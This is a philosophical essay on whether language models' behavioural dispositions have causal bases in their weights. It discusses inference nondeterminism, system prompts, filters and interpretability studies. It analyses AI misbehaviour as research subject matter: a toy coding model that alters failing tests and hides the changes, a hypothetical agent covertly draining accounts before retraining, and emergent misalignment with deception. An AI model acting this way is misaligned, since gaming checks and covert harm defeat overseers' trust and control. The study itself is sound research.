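If two networks run on the same program and have the same weights, they would respond in the same way to every input, including those nobody has tried. So if two networks on the same program would respond differently to some input, their weights differ. P and R behave the same but have different weights, so we can't infer different behaviour from different weights, or the same weights from the same behaviour. Two networks that agree on all the tested inputs may still differ on others.

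With four possible inputs, a tester can try them all, but no one can do this for a language model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of 20 tokens, and many prompts are much longer. People who test language models therefore always leave some inputs untested, like someone who has not yet tried (1, 1).

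### The cause of the output

The 1982 argument had to rely on something like universal causation to establish that the breaking of a glass has a cause. An argument about a network needs only the much weaker premise that each step inside the computation causes the next, which can be true even if events elsewhere have no causes.

When P receives the input (1, 1), the chip adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and stores the result as *h*. It then multiplies *h* by 2, subtracts 1 and stores the result as *y*. Engineers design chips so that earlier stored numbers produce later ones, and we can check that they do by changing one number and leaving the others alone. If someone replaces the 2 with a 0, P becomes Q and no longer acts on (1, 1).

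A program that replays a recording of P's run displays the same numbers in the same order, but the displayed *h* doesn't produce the displayed *y*, just as one frame of a film doesn't produce the next. The assumption about causes is therefore true of a running network but false of the recording. Changing the weights would make no difference to the recording, so we can tell by experiment which of the two we have.

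Experiments of this kind also help show whether a property is operative, as a causal basis must be. When Q receives (1, 1), its *h* is 1, as in P, so *h* correctly indicates that both inputs are 1. But Q multiplies *h* by 0, so *h* contributes nothing to the output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) discusses the same possibility in language models. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to read information off a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, they can edit the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

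The repaired argument also assumes that part of the cause lies in the object. We supported this for the glass by comparing it with a steel mug that would survive the same blow. For P, the comparison is with Q, and it is much better controlled because the same program can run P and Q on the same chip with the same input. If the program acted on (1, 1) whatever the weights were, Q would act too. It doesn't, so P's weights must be part of the cause.

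A network's weights produce behavior only when a program runs them on a chip, so the program and the chip belong among the background conditions. When a model also depends on long prompts and outside tools, it is harder to say how much of the causal basis is in the network.

The exception for fundamental particles doesn't apply to any of these networks. P's disposition to act on (1, 1) depends on five stored numbers and on how the program combines them, and none of the five has that disposition by itself. The memory cells that hold the numbers depend on electric charge, which may be a bare disposition, but that doesn't affect whether P's disposition has a basis. We can also trace how every part of P contributes to the output.

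### The idle network and the running one

McKitrick's objection about the unstruck glass applies to a network's activations, which are like the cracks that spread through a glass only when someone strikes it. P's *h* is 1 only while P is processing (1, 1), so having that value can't be the basis of a disposition P has when nobody is using it.

The weights, however, are the same whether or not the network is running. P multiplies *h* by 2 when it runs, and the 2 is in memory before anyone supplies an input.

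We had to assume that the glass in the closest possible worlds is intrinsically just like ours. With a network, we don't need other possible worlds. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them exactly, give the copy the input (1, 1) and observe its output while the original stays idle. Nobody can duplicate a glass that exactly. The test also leaves the copied network intact, so researchers can repeat it as often as they like, whereas striking a fragile glass destroys it. But they can't test an input that nobody has thought of or knows how to produce.

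Running an ordinary network doesn't alter its weights, so the input can't add or remove the property the network needs to act. This satisfies the last of the added premises, which excludes finks. A system could be an exception if it adjusted its weights after reading a prompt but before answering it, or if an operator watched for a certain prompt and switched to another model whenever it arrived, as the sorcerer watches over the glass. Masks are more familiar than finks. For example, if a filter blocks a model's answer before the user sees it, the network is still disposed to produce that answer.

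All of this assumes that the network has the disposition. We can see that it has P, but Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act. They think the answer depends on whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. The causal thesis can't settle that question. If a model alters its tests under one wording of the task but not another, the argument implies that there is a basis for altering tests in response to the first wording, but it gives us no reason to expect a basis for any broader disposition.

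### Does the same input always give the same output?

The repaired argument includes the premise that the whole world is deterministic. Applied to a network, it requires only that the computation be deterministic. Engineers build chips so that chance events in the hardware almost never change a stored number, so whether physics is deterministic matters little here.

On paper, the same weights and the same input always give the same scores. In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt even when the operator turns sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. (The temperature is a number by which the program divides the scores before turning them into probabilities, so that lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring token more strongly.)

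Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary at temperature zero. The researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

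The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a typical program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Rounding errors in a language model are usually tiny, but when two tokens have nearly the same score, they can determine which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that pick.

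Thinking Machines Lab found that, when language models run, the order changes because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore influence the answer. A popular explanation had been that the GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. When the lab rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical.

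The server is still deterministic, since it produces the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. In the earlier notation, *f*(*I*, *E*, *S*), the batch is part of the surroundings, *E*. To a user who sees only the prompt and the answer, the model resembles the rubber bands that behaved differently despite being alike in every relevant respect, but in the model's case investigators found a relevant difference outside the bearer.

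A network's output also depends on the hardware it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size with sampling turned off. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across these settings with a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computer used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of the additions regardless of the chip. A network's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

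Cooper and colleagues also found a difference that looked like an effect of the hardware but came from an unintended change in the stimulus. One model's software automatically inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different results on different GPUs, although the results would have matched if the date had stayed the same.

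*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guarantees the same output for the same prompt and random seed, regardless of which other requests are running, where the request sits in the batch, or the order in which requests arrive. The guarantee assumes that the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips also stay the same. This list is a very good model for specifying the stimulus and background conditions of a network's disposition.

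Operators can therefore make the determinism premise true, but doing so usually slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests lost 56% of its speed when only one of them needed a deterministic answer. The CoRun system recovers much of the lost speed by padding batches to a constant size during generation. Researchers studying one disposition can usually accept the slowdown, whereas a company serving millions of users may prefer to let the wording vary.

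Many dispositions remain surefire despite this variation. All 1,000 answers about Feynman placed his birth in New York, so the model's disposition to give the right city was surefire in this test, even though its disposition to write "Queens" was not. Rounding also can't change which token scores highest if it shifts each score by at most ε and the top token leads by more than 2ε. When Network P acts, its *y* is a full unit above its threshold, so no ordinary rounding error could stop it from acting.

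The variation is more worrying when behaviour is close to a boundary. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching alone changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Automatic scoring suggested that it sometimes did in three small models, but a manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which implies an overall rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the measured rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%. Kadadekar then reran 55 of the cases whose scores had changed, some about safety and some about general knowledge. Of these, 22 changed again with standard software, and none changed with software that fixes the order of additions. So for nearly every request, the weights determine whether the model refuses, but for a few the answer also depends on the batch.

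### When the program samples

Operators usually leave sampling on, so identical scores can lead to different tokens. Suppose P acts with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*y*)) instead of acting whenever *y* is positive. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives this value for the first of two options with scores *y* and 0. On the input (1, 1), *y* is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. On the other three inputs, the probability is about 0.27. Q acts with a probability of about 0.27 on every input, so P and Q still differ only on (1, 1).

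This fits the argument if we count the random numbers as part of the stimulus. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and acts if the draw is below 0.73. With a draw of 0.4, P always acts on (1, 1), and with a draw of 0.9 it never does. Language models ordinarily use a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. Hydari and Iqbal show that the same point holds for whole texts. If two copies of a model start with the same text and the same seed, and their computations are deterministic, they choose the same first token. Their texts and generator states then still match when they choose the next token, and so on to the end. On this description, the network has a surefire disposition to produce a particular text in response to a prompt and a seed.

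The alternative is to leave the seed out and say that P has a probabilistic disposition. Its causal basis then only has to be sufficient for the chance of 0.73. It was doubtful whether the nucleus of a radioactive atom *causes* the chance of decay, but there is much less reason for doubt with a network. Nothing in an atom computes a probability before the atom decays, whereas the program that runs P computes 0.73 from the weights and the input, stores it in memory and compares the random number with it, so the stored probability has ordinary causes and effects.

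Whether 0.73 is a real chance seems to depend on whether we hold the seed fixed. Eagle argues that a coin has some chance of landing heads if and only if it can land heads, and that what "can" and "chance" mean depends on the context. P can act or not act given its weights and the input, but it can do only one thing if we also hold the seed fixed, which is why someone might object that 0.73 isn't a real chance. Both descriptions seem legitimate, and P's disposition has a causal basis on either.

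Rounding affects these probabilities too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying batches of other prompts and compared four models' probabilities for their ten leading tokens. For about 90% of these probabilities, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01%, but for about 1% the difference reached 5%. The largest shifts were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because under the formula a given change in *y* has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. If rounding raised *y* from 1 to 1.1, P's probability of acting would rise from 0.73 to 0.75, but the same change in *y* would raise a probability of 0.99 by less than 0.001. The weights and the input therefore fix the chance only approximately, and its exact value also depends on the batch.

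### A basis that comes too easily

The repaired argument works better for networks than for glasses, but its conclusion about networks is less interesting. Let *W* be all of a network's weights together with its architecture, the arrangement of operations that combines them. Given a prompt and the right background conditions, *W* is sufficient for the output or for its probability, and is causally operative in producing the output. So *W* satisfies the 1982 definition of a causal basis.

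*W* is the causal basis of every disposition the network has, whether that is a tendency to alter tests it can't pass or a tendency to overuse semicolons. In the same way, a glass's entire physical state is a basis of its fragility, its transparency and its tendency to ring when tapped, which is true but uninformative.

*W* isn't quite as empty as the property of being identical with glass *a*, which Hoffman offered as a basis for the fragility of Mackie's glass. *W* helps to produce the output, and anyone who has it can copy the network and see how it responds to a new prompt. But running the copy only shows us what the network does, and we wanted to know what about the network makes it do that.

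A natural remedy is to exclude from the basis whatever the output doesn't need. The word "operative" in the 1982 definition already excludes some weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only some of the network's parts, so the weights in the other parts do nothing for that token. We could go further and require the basis to be minimally sufficient, so that nothing in it is superfluous. McKitrick considers a similar requirement for a property to count as a cause, but doubts that it picks out a single set of properties for each effect.

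Network P supports the doubt. Its output weight is exactly 2, but any value above 1 would also make it act on (1, 1) if its other weights stayed the same. The basis could therefore be having a weight of 2 or having a weight above 1. McKitrick's scale example presents a similar choice, between weighing 21 pounds and weighing more than 20 pounds, and she counts both as causes.

A less specific property can be more useful. Suppose a network computes *h* = max(0, *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ − *c*) and *y* = *vh* − *d*, where *d* is positive. It acts on (1, 1) exactly when *v* · max(0, *a* + *b* − *c*) is greater than *d*. In P and R, the left side is 2 and *d* is 1, so both networks act. In Q, the left side is 0, so it does not act. P and R therefore share the property of satisfying this inequality, despite their different weights. We can also use the inequality to find ways to remove the disposition from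 P, such as raising *c* from 1 to 1.5.

The disposition of the physical network is distinct from the state of its memory. A machine with P's weights in its memory acts on (1, 1) because of the laws that govern its chips, and under different laws the same pattern of charges might produce nothing. One might object that the inequality merely restates the disposition, so P's disposition could seem bare. McKitrick doesn't count two properties as distinct if having one entails having the other, and given the architecture, the inequality entails a positive *y* by arithmetic alone. But from the inequality we can calculate only the value of a function, and what a machine will do also depends on physical laws.

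A language model has a similar condition for each prompt, but stating it could require billions of weights, and millions might remain even after removing the unnecessary ones. The argument doesn't guarantee a smaller or better organised basis, and only experiments can show whether a particular disposition has one.

Someone who agrees with Ryle could therefore accept everything the argument establishes about networks, since it shows only that a model's outputs depend on its weights, which nobody who predicts those outputs disputes. To show that a goal such as passing tests is more than a pattern in the outputs, a critic of Ryle would have to find a property narrower than *W* that produces the test-passing but not everything else the model does.

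## Is the basis in the weights or partly in the surroundings?

A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and the user of a deployed model writes only part of that input. The company offering the model usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The software may also add notes saved from earlier conversations, documents retrieved from a database, and descriptions of tools the model can use. If any of these changes, the same weights may produce a different response to the same request, so a model's apparent goal may depend partly on things outside its weights.

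Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings.

### Keys, cities and planets

The orthodox view is that an object's dispositions don't depend on its surroundings. Lewis held that intrinsic duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. Molnar thought that any account of dispositions must preserve this, and Mark Johnston held that a disposition's basis must lie in the object's intrinsic properties.

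McKitrick tests the view by imagining perfect duplicates in different surroundings but under the same laws of nature. If one has a disposition that the other lacks, the disposition is extrinsic. The duplicate can be the same object at another time. For example, Sydney Shoemaker's key is disposed to open his front door, but it loses this disposition if someone replaces the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

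Her other examples work the same way. If weight is the disposition to produce a certain reading on a scale in the local gravity, an astronaut's weight changes on the way to the Moon. A city protected by a foreign country's missile defences becomes vulnerable if that country withdraws them, even if nothing inside the city changes. And an astronomer who reports that Saturn will be visible tonight for the first time this year isn't reporting a change in Saturn itself.

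One reply is that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps when the lock on the door changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker thought that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" does not express a genuine property. McKitrick agrees that the key is disposed to open locks of that type, but thinks it is also disposed to open the front door. If a locksmith altered the lock and the key together, the key would no longer open locks of the old type, but its owner wouldn't mind as long as it still opened the door.

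McKitrick doesn't count every such case as an extrinsic disposition. The philosopher A. D. Smith imagined a sturdy wooden block that astronauts take to Neptune, where it shatters when one of them knocks it to the ground. Smith concluded that the block had become fragile. McKitrick answers that the block was always disposed to shatter when knocked down *on Neptune*. "Fragile" refers to one disposition when we assume conditions on Earth and to another when we assume conditions on Neptune, and the journey didn't change whether the block had either one. Weight is different because its definition refers to the gravity wherever the object is.

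In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) defends the orthodox view, arguing that the key is still disposed to open the door because it would open it if someone put the old lock back. But by that standard every key is disposed to open every door, since any key would open any door fitted with a suitable lock. McKitrick makes a similar point about fame. Your neighbour isn't as recognisable as Bill Clinton, even if there is some possible society in which everyone recognises your neighbour.

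Park also argues that the city stays vulnerable behind its defences, because it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed them. This seems to support McKitrick, since it suggests that the city isn't vulnerable now. Park defines dispositions as requiring a possible interaction in which both objects change. An astronomer who looks at Saturn doesn't change it, so Park concludes that Saturn has no disposition to be seen. McKitrick has no reason to accept Park's definition.

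Park's broader objection is that extrinsic dispositions are causally inert, so we gain nothing by believing in them. Park attributes the premise to McKitrick, but the passage Park quotes says only that we can't defend their causal role by identifying them with intrinsic properties. Knowing about an extrinsic disposition can also be useful even if the disposition causes nothing. For example, a general who learns that a city has lost its defences can better predict what would happen in an attack.

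### Does an extrinsic disposition need an extrinsic basis?

Contessa (2010) argues in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* that even if some dispositions are extrinsic, as McKitrick holds, all their causal bases could still be intrinsic to the object. For example, a key's power to open a door depends on the lock, but the causal basis of that power could simply be the key's shape.

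In an online discussion of the draft, a commenter suggested that the basis should instead be a relation, such as having a shape that corresponds to the pins in whatever lock is on the door. Contessa replied that the key has no such property in addition to its shape. Similarly, if two people each have a mass of 70 kg, neither has the further property of having the same mass as the other.

This view conflicts with the 1982 definition, which Contessa's paper criticises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By that definition, the basis and the stimulus must together be sufficient for the manifestation. Suppose the stimulus is someone putting the key into this door and turning it. The key's shape and the turn are not sufficient for the door to open, because the door might have a different lock. So the definition implies that the shape is at most part of the basis of the key's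 disposition to open the door.

Prior and colleagues could add the lock to the stimulus, so that the disposition is to open the door when someone turns the key *while the door has this type of lock*. Contessa points out that this makes the disposition intrinsic, because the key keeps it when the lock changes. We can convert any extrinsic disposition this way, but doing so doesn't show that the original description was false. Prior and colleagues could also add the lock to the basis, since they don't require the basis to be intrinsic, but we have seen that this makes bases too easy to find. Or they could drop the sufficiency requirement, but then we could no longer infer what will happen from knowing that an object has the basis and undergoes the stimulus.

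### One model under two system prompts

The same options arise for a model and its system prompt. Let network P, which computes *h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) and *y* = 2*h* − 1, represent a coding model. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the system prompt says that passing the tests matters most, and 0 otherwise. Let *x*₂ be 1 if the model's honest attempt at the code fails the tests, and 0 otherwise. P alters the tests when *y* is greater than 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

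On one description, the network is the bearer, and everything it receives is part of the stimulus. P is disposed to alter the tests when it has that system prompt and its code fails, and the basis of this disposition is in the weights. P keeps the disposition if the operator changes the prompt, much as the wooden block, while still on Earth, is disposed to shatter on Neptune.

On the other description, the bearer is the deployed system, which includes the stored system prompt. With *x*₁ fixed at 1, *h* = *x*₂, so *y* = 2*x*₂ − 1. This system is disposed to alter the tests whenever its code fails, and the basis is the weights together with the prompt. If the operator changes the prompt so that *x*₁ is 0, *y* is −1 whether or not the code fails, so the system loses the disposition even though its weights have not changed.

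| | Network as bearer | Deployed system as bearer |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | The system prompt and failing code | Failing code |
| Basis | The weights | The weights and the system prompt |
| If the operator changes the prompt | The disposition remains, but part of its stimulus is missing | The disposition is gone |

No experiment could favour one description over the other, because they predict the same outputs. If *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) is the function that P computes, the second description replaces it with *g*(*x*₂) = *f*(1, *x*₂). In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis says something similar about a disc that looks yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to cause a sensation in the viewer, that the viewer is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the two together form a system disposed to respond when its parts meet. Lewis thinks that in ordinary cases it doesn't matter which we say.

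Contessa's view also lets us describe the network itself as having an extrinsic disposition. While the operator's prompt is in place, P is disposed to alter the tests whenever its code fails. It loses this disposition when the prompt changes, even though the basis remains in the weights. People speak similarly when they say that a model "has become" more cautious since the company rewrote its instructions.

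The choice matters more when we compare P with another network. Suppose network N ignores the system prompt, computes *h* = max(0, *x*₂) and *y* = 2*h* − 1, and, like P, alters the tests when *y* is greater than 0.

| System prompt puts passing first? | Code fails? | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | alters the tests | alters the tests |
| Yes | No | leaves them alone | leaves them alone |
| No | Yes | leaves them alone | alters the tests |
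| No | No | leaves them alone | leaves them alone |

The two systems behave identically under the prompt that puts passing first, so testing only the deployed systems can't distinguish them. But if the prompt changed, N would still have the goal of passing the tests, and P would not. Treating the networks as the bearers makes this difference explicit. A customer who only wants to know what the coding assistant will do under the same prompt can treat the whole system as the bearer and ignore the difference.

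A language model may fall somewhere between P and N. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions allows for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an object is disposed to produce *M* in circumstances *C* if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that fall under *C*. One object is more disposed than another if its proportion is greater. So if one model would alter failing tests under 90 of 100 system prompts and another would do so under 5, the first is more disposed to alter failing tests.

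The result depends on which 100 prompts the researchers choose. If many of them tell the model to cheat, the proportion may be high for any model that follows instructions. It means little that *some* prompt would make a model alter its tests, just as it means little that the neighbour would be famous in some other society. It means more if the model responds to a bland prompt by carrying out an elaborate plan to alter the tests and hide the changes. The prompt doesn't contain the details of the plan, so if the model has no other source for them, they must come from the weights.

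### Memory, documents and tools

A memory store can make a goal last without any change in the weights. Suppose a model working for a client saves the note "this client only cares whether the tests pass", and the software inserts the note into every later conversation. The model may then alter tests for that client until someone deletes the note. The note is as much a part of the basis as the weights are if the bearer of the disposition is the whole system, but it is part of the stimulus if the bearer is the network alone, even though the network wrote it.

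The repaired 1982 argument, which excludes finks, is harder to apply to a whole system when that system retrieves documents. A prompt doesn't change an ordinary network's weights. But suppose a user's request causes the software to retrieve a policy document that forbids editing tests. If the system's basis includes whatever is currently in the prompt, the request has changed the basis before the model could act, as a fink does. We can avoid this by counting the whole database and the retrieval software as part of the system from the start. The request then only triggers a mechanism the system already had, but the basis now includes every document the software might retrieve.

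When a network uses tools, it can be unclear what the disposition belongs to. A network that only produces text can't delete a file, but it may be able to if an operator connects it to a program that runs its commands. The program is like the lock on Shoemaker's door. It makes no decisions, so it seems natural to say that the network is disposed to delete files while connected to it, and to look for at least part of the basis in the network's weights.

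Now suppose that the "tool" is a second AI agent that deletes files on its own initiative whenever the network mentions a shortage of space. This case is more like Willie's, where Lewis attributed the dangerous disposition to the big brother. A researcher who searched the first network's weights for the basis of the deletions would mostly be looking in the wrong place.

### Filters and retraining

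Companies often place filters around a model. An output filter withholds answers that it classifies as dangerous, and an input filter stops dangerous requests. If the network is the bearer of the disposition to give users dangerous information, both filters can mask that disposition. The network still writes the dangerous answer when an output filter withholds it, but it never receives a request that an input filter stops, as if someone had caught the hammer before it reached the glass.

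Lewis suspected that talk of masks might be only a way of describing these cases, since we can specify the stimulus more precisely instead. Described that second way, the network is disposed to give users dangerous information when they ask for it *without a filter in the way*.

If the deployed system is the bearer, its filters are parts of it, and it is less clear that they can mask its dispositions. Choi argues that a thing is not fragile if its own internal make-up would destroy the relevant microstructure when someone struck it. A similar view about masks would imply that a chatbot with a completely reliable filter isn't disposed to give out dangerous information, even though the network inside it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers reject Choi's view.

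But the result seems right for words like "safe" and "dangerous". McKitrick observes that we call a glass fragile even when it is wrapped in packing, but we don't say that a defended city is as vulnerable as an undefended one. The defences reduce the city's vulnerability rather than merely masking it. In the same way, a filter can make a chatbot safer without changing the network's dispositions, though anyone who steals the weights gets the network without the filter.

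Retraining changes the weights, so it can remove a disposition from the network itself. It is usually not a fink, because it happens after the disposition has manifested, as when an operator finds that a model has altered some tests and retrains it the following week. It is more like the annealing that Lewis's glass-blowers do to make a new joint less fragile.

Retraining could act as a fink if the disposition took long enough to manifest. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's accounts is disposed to empty one of them through small transfers over a year, but the first few transfers would lead the operator to retrain it. The retraining would remove the disposition before the account was empty, just as a circuit breaker can cut off a current before it electrocutes anyone. Lewis points out that in such cases the disposition to *begin* the process is not finkish. The agent would still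 make the first few transfers, and an auditor could look for them.

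## What have experiments found when they looked for a basis?

Learning about one of a network's dispositions requires finding a narrower property than all of its weights together. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such properties mainly behind undesirable dispositions, such as giving harmful advice. They have found small parts of networks that strongly affect the behaviour. They have also found parts that seemed to be the basis but had little effect, and parts that affected the behaviour in one model but not in another.

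### What would count as finding one?

Network P acts on the input (1, 1) and network Q never acts, and they differ only in the weight that multiplies *h*. That weight passes three tests:

- Presence: networks with the disposition have the property, and similar networks without the disposition lack it. The weight is 2 in P and 0 in Q.
- Addition: giving the property to a network that lacks it produces the behaviour. If someone changes Q's weight to 2, Q acts on (1, 1).
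- Removal: taking the property away stops the behaviour. If someone changes P's weight to 0, P no longer acts.

Finding a property in networks that have a disposition shows only a correlation. Adding the property helps test the 1982 paper's requirement that the basis and the stimulus together be sufficient for the manifestation or for its chance of occurring, and removing it helps test the requirement that the basis be operative. In a language model, a narrow property is sufficient only in combination with many other weights, such as those that produce grammatical text. The tests therefore identify only the part of the basis that distinguishes a network with the disposition from one without it.

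The tests need controls, because wiping the chip's memory would also stop P from acting but would reveal nothing about P's disposition. Researchers therefore check that the altered model still writes coherent text and that similar random changes have less effect.

Most experiments change activations, which is easier than changing weights. For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of activations, *a*, often thousands of numbers long. We can treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and many traits seem to correspond to directions in the space. To steer a model along a direction *v*, researchers replace *a* with *a* + *kv* while the model runs, where *k* is a number they choose. To ablate the direction, they subtract *a*'s component along *v*.

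An idle network has no activations, so the basis would be both the weights that produce activity along the direction in response to the prompt and the weights that turn that activity into output. Steering tests only the second set, because the researchers supply the activity themselves.

### Information the model may not use

A model might not use the information that a probe reads from its activations, just as network Q doesn't use *h*. Even when the model does use it, the best direction for reading the information may be a poor one for steering the model.

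*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why. A standard linear probe weights the activations by Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ describes how the activations vary together within each group. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The concept raises the first by 1 and does not change the second. The formula then gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.9, because the probe relies heavily on the second activation to cancel noise in the first. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore lower the second activation, which the concept never does.

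In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the activation directions that indicate truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B differ from those that affect its answers. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe for truthfulness. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 features.

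Ablating 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and ablating random sets changed about 1%. The model still gave a valid answer every time. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating shared features then changed 12% of the answers, and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

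The shared features therefore meet the requirement of causal operation for a disposition to answer "True". Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct. Removing the features didn't make the model more honest.

A null result from steering can also be hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified the truth perfectly, but small amounts of steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The model had given none before steering either, so the experiment could have detected an increase in truthfulness but not a decrease.

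### Steering by the wrong route

Addition tests can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one extra activation, *g*, that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. No later weights use *g*. A different activation, *n*, determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

Suppose *g* is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both, and the model writes "is" whenever *n* is negative. A researcher searches for a direction along which exchanging the two subjects changes the verb. The search could find one along which *n* rises by 4 whenever *g* rises by 2. Moving "the man" along it until *g* is 1 raises *n* to 3, and the model writes "are". Moving "the woman" the other way until *g* is −1 lowers *n* to −5, and the model writes "is". The intervention works every time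 and suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women, which it never does.

Sutter and colleagues found such directions in real models, including one for this nonsensical rule about verbs. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which plausibly stores whether to carry a one. Their intervention could switch off the supposed carry, so that 27 + 64 gave 81. But when they removed the two dimensions of activation space that the intervention used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%.

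The property was therefore sufficient to control the answer, but apparently not operative when the model added numbers normally. Sutter and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding that it wasn't operative, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, much as Paterson's vial stays deadly without one of its poisons. An operative property can therefore fail the removal test. Passing the addition test doesn't show that a property is operative either, so researchers need to run both tests and also measure what the model does without intervention.

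### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to find directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method starts with only a description of the trait. The persona vector is the average activation in responses that show the trait minus the average in responses that don't. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the method to 240 traits, using one set of system prompts to encourage each trait and another to discourage it.

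Adding these vectors often brings out the corresponding traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), models showed a trait more strongly as the researchers added larger multiples of its vector, although traits that conflicted with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to bring out even with strong steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studied evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas, treats the choice of steering strength as a trade-off between expressing the trait and writing well.

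Such results support sufficiency in the sense of the 1982 definition. Given the prompt and the rest of the network, activity along the vector raises the chance of behaviour that shows the trait. The results don't establish that the same activity produces the trait without steering.

Subtracting a persona vector can suppress a trait, including one introduced by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). But this may only mask the trait rather than remove it. For example, a strong push towards politeness might make a model polite regardless of what had been making it rude. A better test is to ablate the direction, or to return activity along it to the level in a model without the trait.

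### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to give incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. This is useful for studying causal bases because researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which is nearly the same but lacks the disposition.

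Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of responses incoherent. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They could also separate all the misaligned models they compared from the aligned ones by how much the feature's activity had increased.

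This is good evidence of both presence and sufficiency. The evidence of causal operation is weaker, because steering away from the feature could mask the disposition. The feature also does not always match the behaviour. GPT-4o models that learned to cheat on programming tests showed more activity in the toxic persona feature. They scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive in other tests. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned answers with little activity in the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that this was a different effect, since those models were also often incoherent.

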